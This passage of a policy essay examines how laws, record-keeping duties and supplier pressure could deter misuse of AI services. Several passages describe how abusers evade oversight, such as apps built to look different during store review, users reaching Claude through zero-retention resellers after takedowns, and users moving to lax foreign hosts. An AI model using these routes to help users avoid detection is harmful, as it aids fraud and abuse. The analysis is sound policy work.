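That freedom gives providers an incentive not to look for misuse. Suppose each report costs a provider $100 in staff time. A provider that looks carefully and finds 600 cases a month spends $60,000 on reports, on top of the cost of looking. One that keeps no logs and hears about five cases from victims spends $500. The careful provider may also appear worse in published statistics because it reports more cases. De Mello Barreto points out that Meta reports abuse images on public Facebook pages but can't detect them in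 WhatsApp's encrypted messages. AI companies could similarly limit what they can detect by putting models on users' devices or developing ways to process text while it remains encrypted.

A duty to keep records removes some of this incentive, because a provider can't avoid the duty by failing to look. The Supreme Court upheld the bank law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. But conversations with an AI can reveal far more than a bank statement, and courts have since given stronger protection to emails and phone location data. De Mello Barreto therefore suggests limits such as scanning only for signs of catastrophic misuse, deleting data after a fixed period and letting users sue if someone misuses their data.

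With those limits, the law would be easier to defend but would not cover most fraud or fake sexual images. It also wouldn't ensure that anyone examined the records. A regulator could test whether providers do by opening accounts and sending requests that imitate misuse, and could fine providers that repeatedly miss them.

### What current laws require about users

Most new AI laws regulate what developers do with their models and say little about who uses them.

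| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires about users |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing | No identity check or logging |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of advanced models | No identity check or logging |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | No general identity check; the code suggests monitoring and vetted access as possible safeguards |
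| China's rules on AI services | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Real-name checks before users can publish through some services; action on illegal use |
| US cloud proposal, 2024 | American cloud companies | Identity checks on foreign customers |

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An ordinary fraud would not qualify. The law applies to companies that train large models, so a host that only rents out another company's open-weight model has no duties under it.

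SB 53 could still make some user checks compulsory indirectly. A large developer must follow its own published plan, so if it promises there to monitor users for signs of weapons research, it breaks the law by not doing so. But this also gives developers a reason to promise less. New York's law is similar and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

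The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its voluntary code of practice gives examples of how to do this, such as limiting access to vetted users at first. Developers can choose other safeguards, so a user refused by one company may not face the same check at the next.

China requires the most of providers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers that find illegal use to act against the user, keep records and report it. Separate rules on synthetic media require real-name checks, which providers can do through a phone number. Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity documents, so they should be harder to replace than the $2 numbers in the earlier examples, although people also buy and sell registered accounts. The generative AI rules don't cover services that Chinese companies offer only to people abroad, so a Chinese provider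 may demand much less of a fraudster in another country than of one in China.

The American cloud proposal came closer to addressing open-weight models, because the largest ones need rented computers. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Companies would have had to question American customers too, because they can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone.

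The proposal met strong opposition. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, doubted that the rule would stop groups such as Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts, and warned that it could divert money from work that does detect attacks. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, asked the government to reconsider. The consultation closed in April 2024, the last step in Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025.

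ITIF's objection is strongest for state hackers. A lone fraudster may not have a stolen company account, and buying one would add to his costs. But even a well-enforced rule can achieve little if it leaves him a good alternative. In the earlier payoff calculation, he left Service A once its detection rate passed 17%, because Service B offered 70% of the quality with little monitoring. Suppose a law makes B as strict as A, and his best alternative is now a small model at home with 40% of the quality and no chance of detection. He would then stay at A until its detection rate reached 30%. But if a foreign host offers what B used to offer, he would still leave once A's detection rate passed 17%, despite the law.

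### Cutting off a lax service's suppliers

Suppliers can act against harmful sites without a new law, and sometimes across borders. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It found that 62 used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. These companies therefore had many chances to act, and they also had millions of honest customers and reputations to protect.

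Losing a supplier can close a site. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sharing fake sexual videos, shut down in May 2025. According to its notice, a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently, the site had lost data, and it would not relaunch. The closure removed a place for exchanging videos and advice, but not the software people used to make the videos.

The same month, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, lost its card processor over sexual content and, under payment pressure, banned models that imitate real people. By July, according to the news site 404 Media, users had copied more than 5,000 of those models to Hugging Face. The files were easy to copy, and a much larger host already existed. Hugging Face could delete them too, but anyone who had already downloaded one would still have it.

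App stores can also remove a service if they can see what it does. Anthropic gave Apple and Google information about the network of deceptive dating apps described earlier. The operator had designed the apps to look different during store reviews and varied the code across more than 20 versions so that the stores wouldn't connect them. The apps could also send customers to outside payment companies and hide this during a review. A store relying only on its own inspection would have missed evidence that Anthropic could see in the operator's requests.

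Pressure on resellers has had similar limits. After Anthropic and its partners took down part of the network serving the virologists' platform, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention.

Suppliers in countries that don't cooperate can replace the ones that withdraw, and someone running a model on a home computer barely needs suppliers. Supplier pressure works best against services that need casual customers, because those services must be easy to find and easy to pay. A site that can take only cryptocurrency and isn't in an app store will probably lose many of the people who would have tried making a fake nude out of curiosity.

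### Would common rules favour large firms and surveillance?

Common rules can protect established companies from competition, even if nobody intends that. Suppose identity checks, secure records and staff to handle reports cost $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a provider that takes in $10 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $5 million. Anti-money-laundering checks burdened small American banks in the same way.

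Exempting small firms would spare them the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt the services to which harmful users are most likely to move. SB 53 has this problem because its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A rule could instead depend on what a model can do, regardless of who hosts it. A small company could then offer an ordinary writing assistant without checking passports, but would have to check them before renting out a model that can break into a company's network.

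Small firms could reduce the cost by using shared tools. The Frontier Model Forum aims to develop safety tools and distribute them beyond its members, but a start-up might not want to depend on its largest competitors for software it legally needs. A public body or an independent company could instead run the checks for all providers, much as credit bureaus serve banks of all sizes.

The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. If every provider had to keep names and prompts, a government with access to them could learn what much of the population had asked about illness, politics or religion. Governments also define crime differently, so records that help to catch fraudsters could also be used in some countries to find dissidents. De Mello Barreto replies that clear legal limits could protect privacy better than the present arrangement, where companies often decide for themselves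 when to help the authorities, but this protection depends on the government respecting those limits.

A rule that requires providers to keep records on their users is most likely to miss the people with the most reason to avoid it. Suppose the rule covers a million users, 1,000 of them harmful, and half of the harmful ones switch to running models on home computers or through foreign hosts. Providers would then be keeping records on about 2,000 honest people for each harmful user who remained. If the rule covered only the most capable models, providers would keep records on fewer honest people, and harmful users would lose more capability by leaving.
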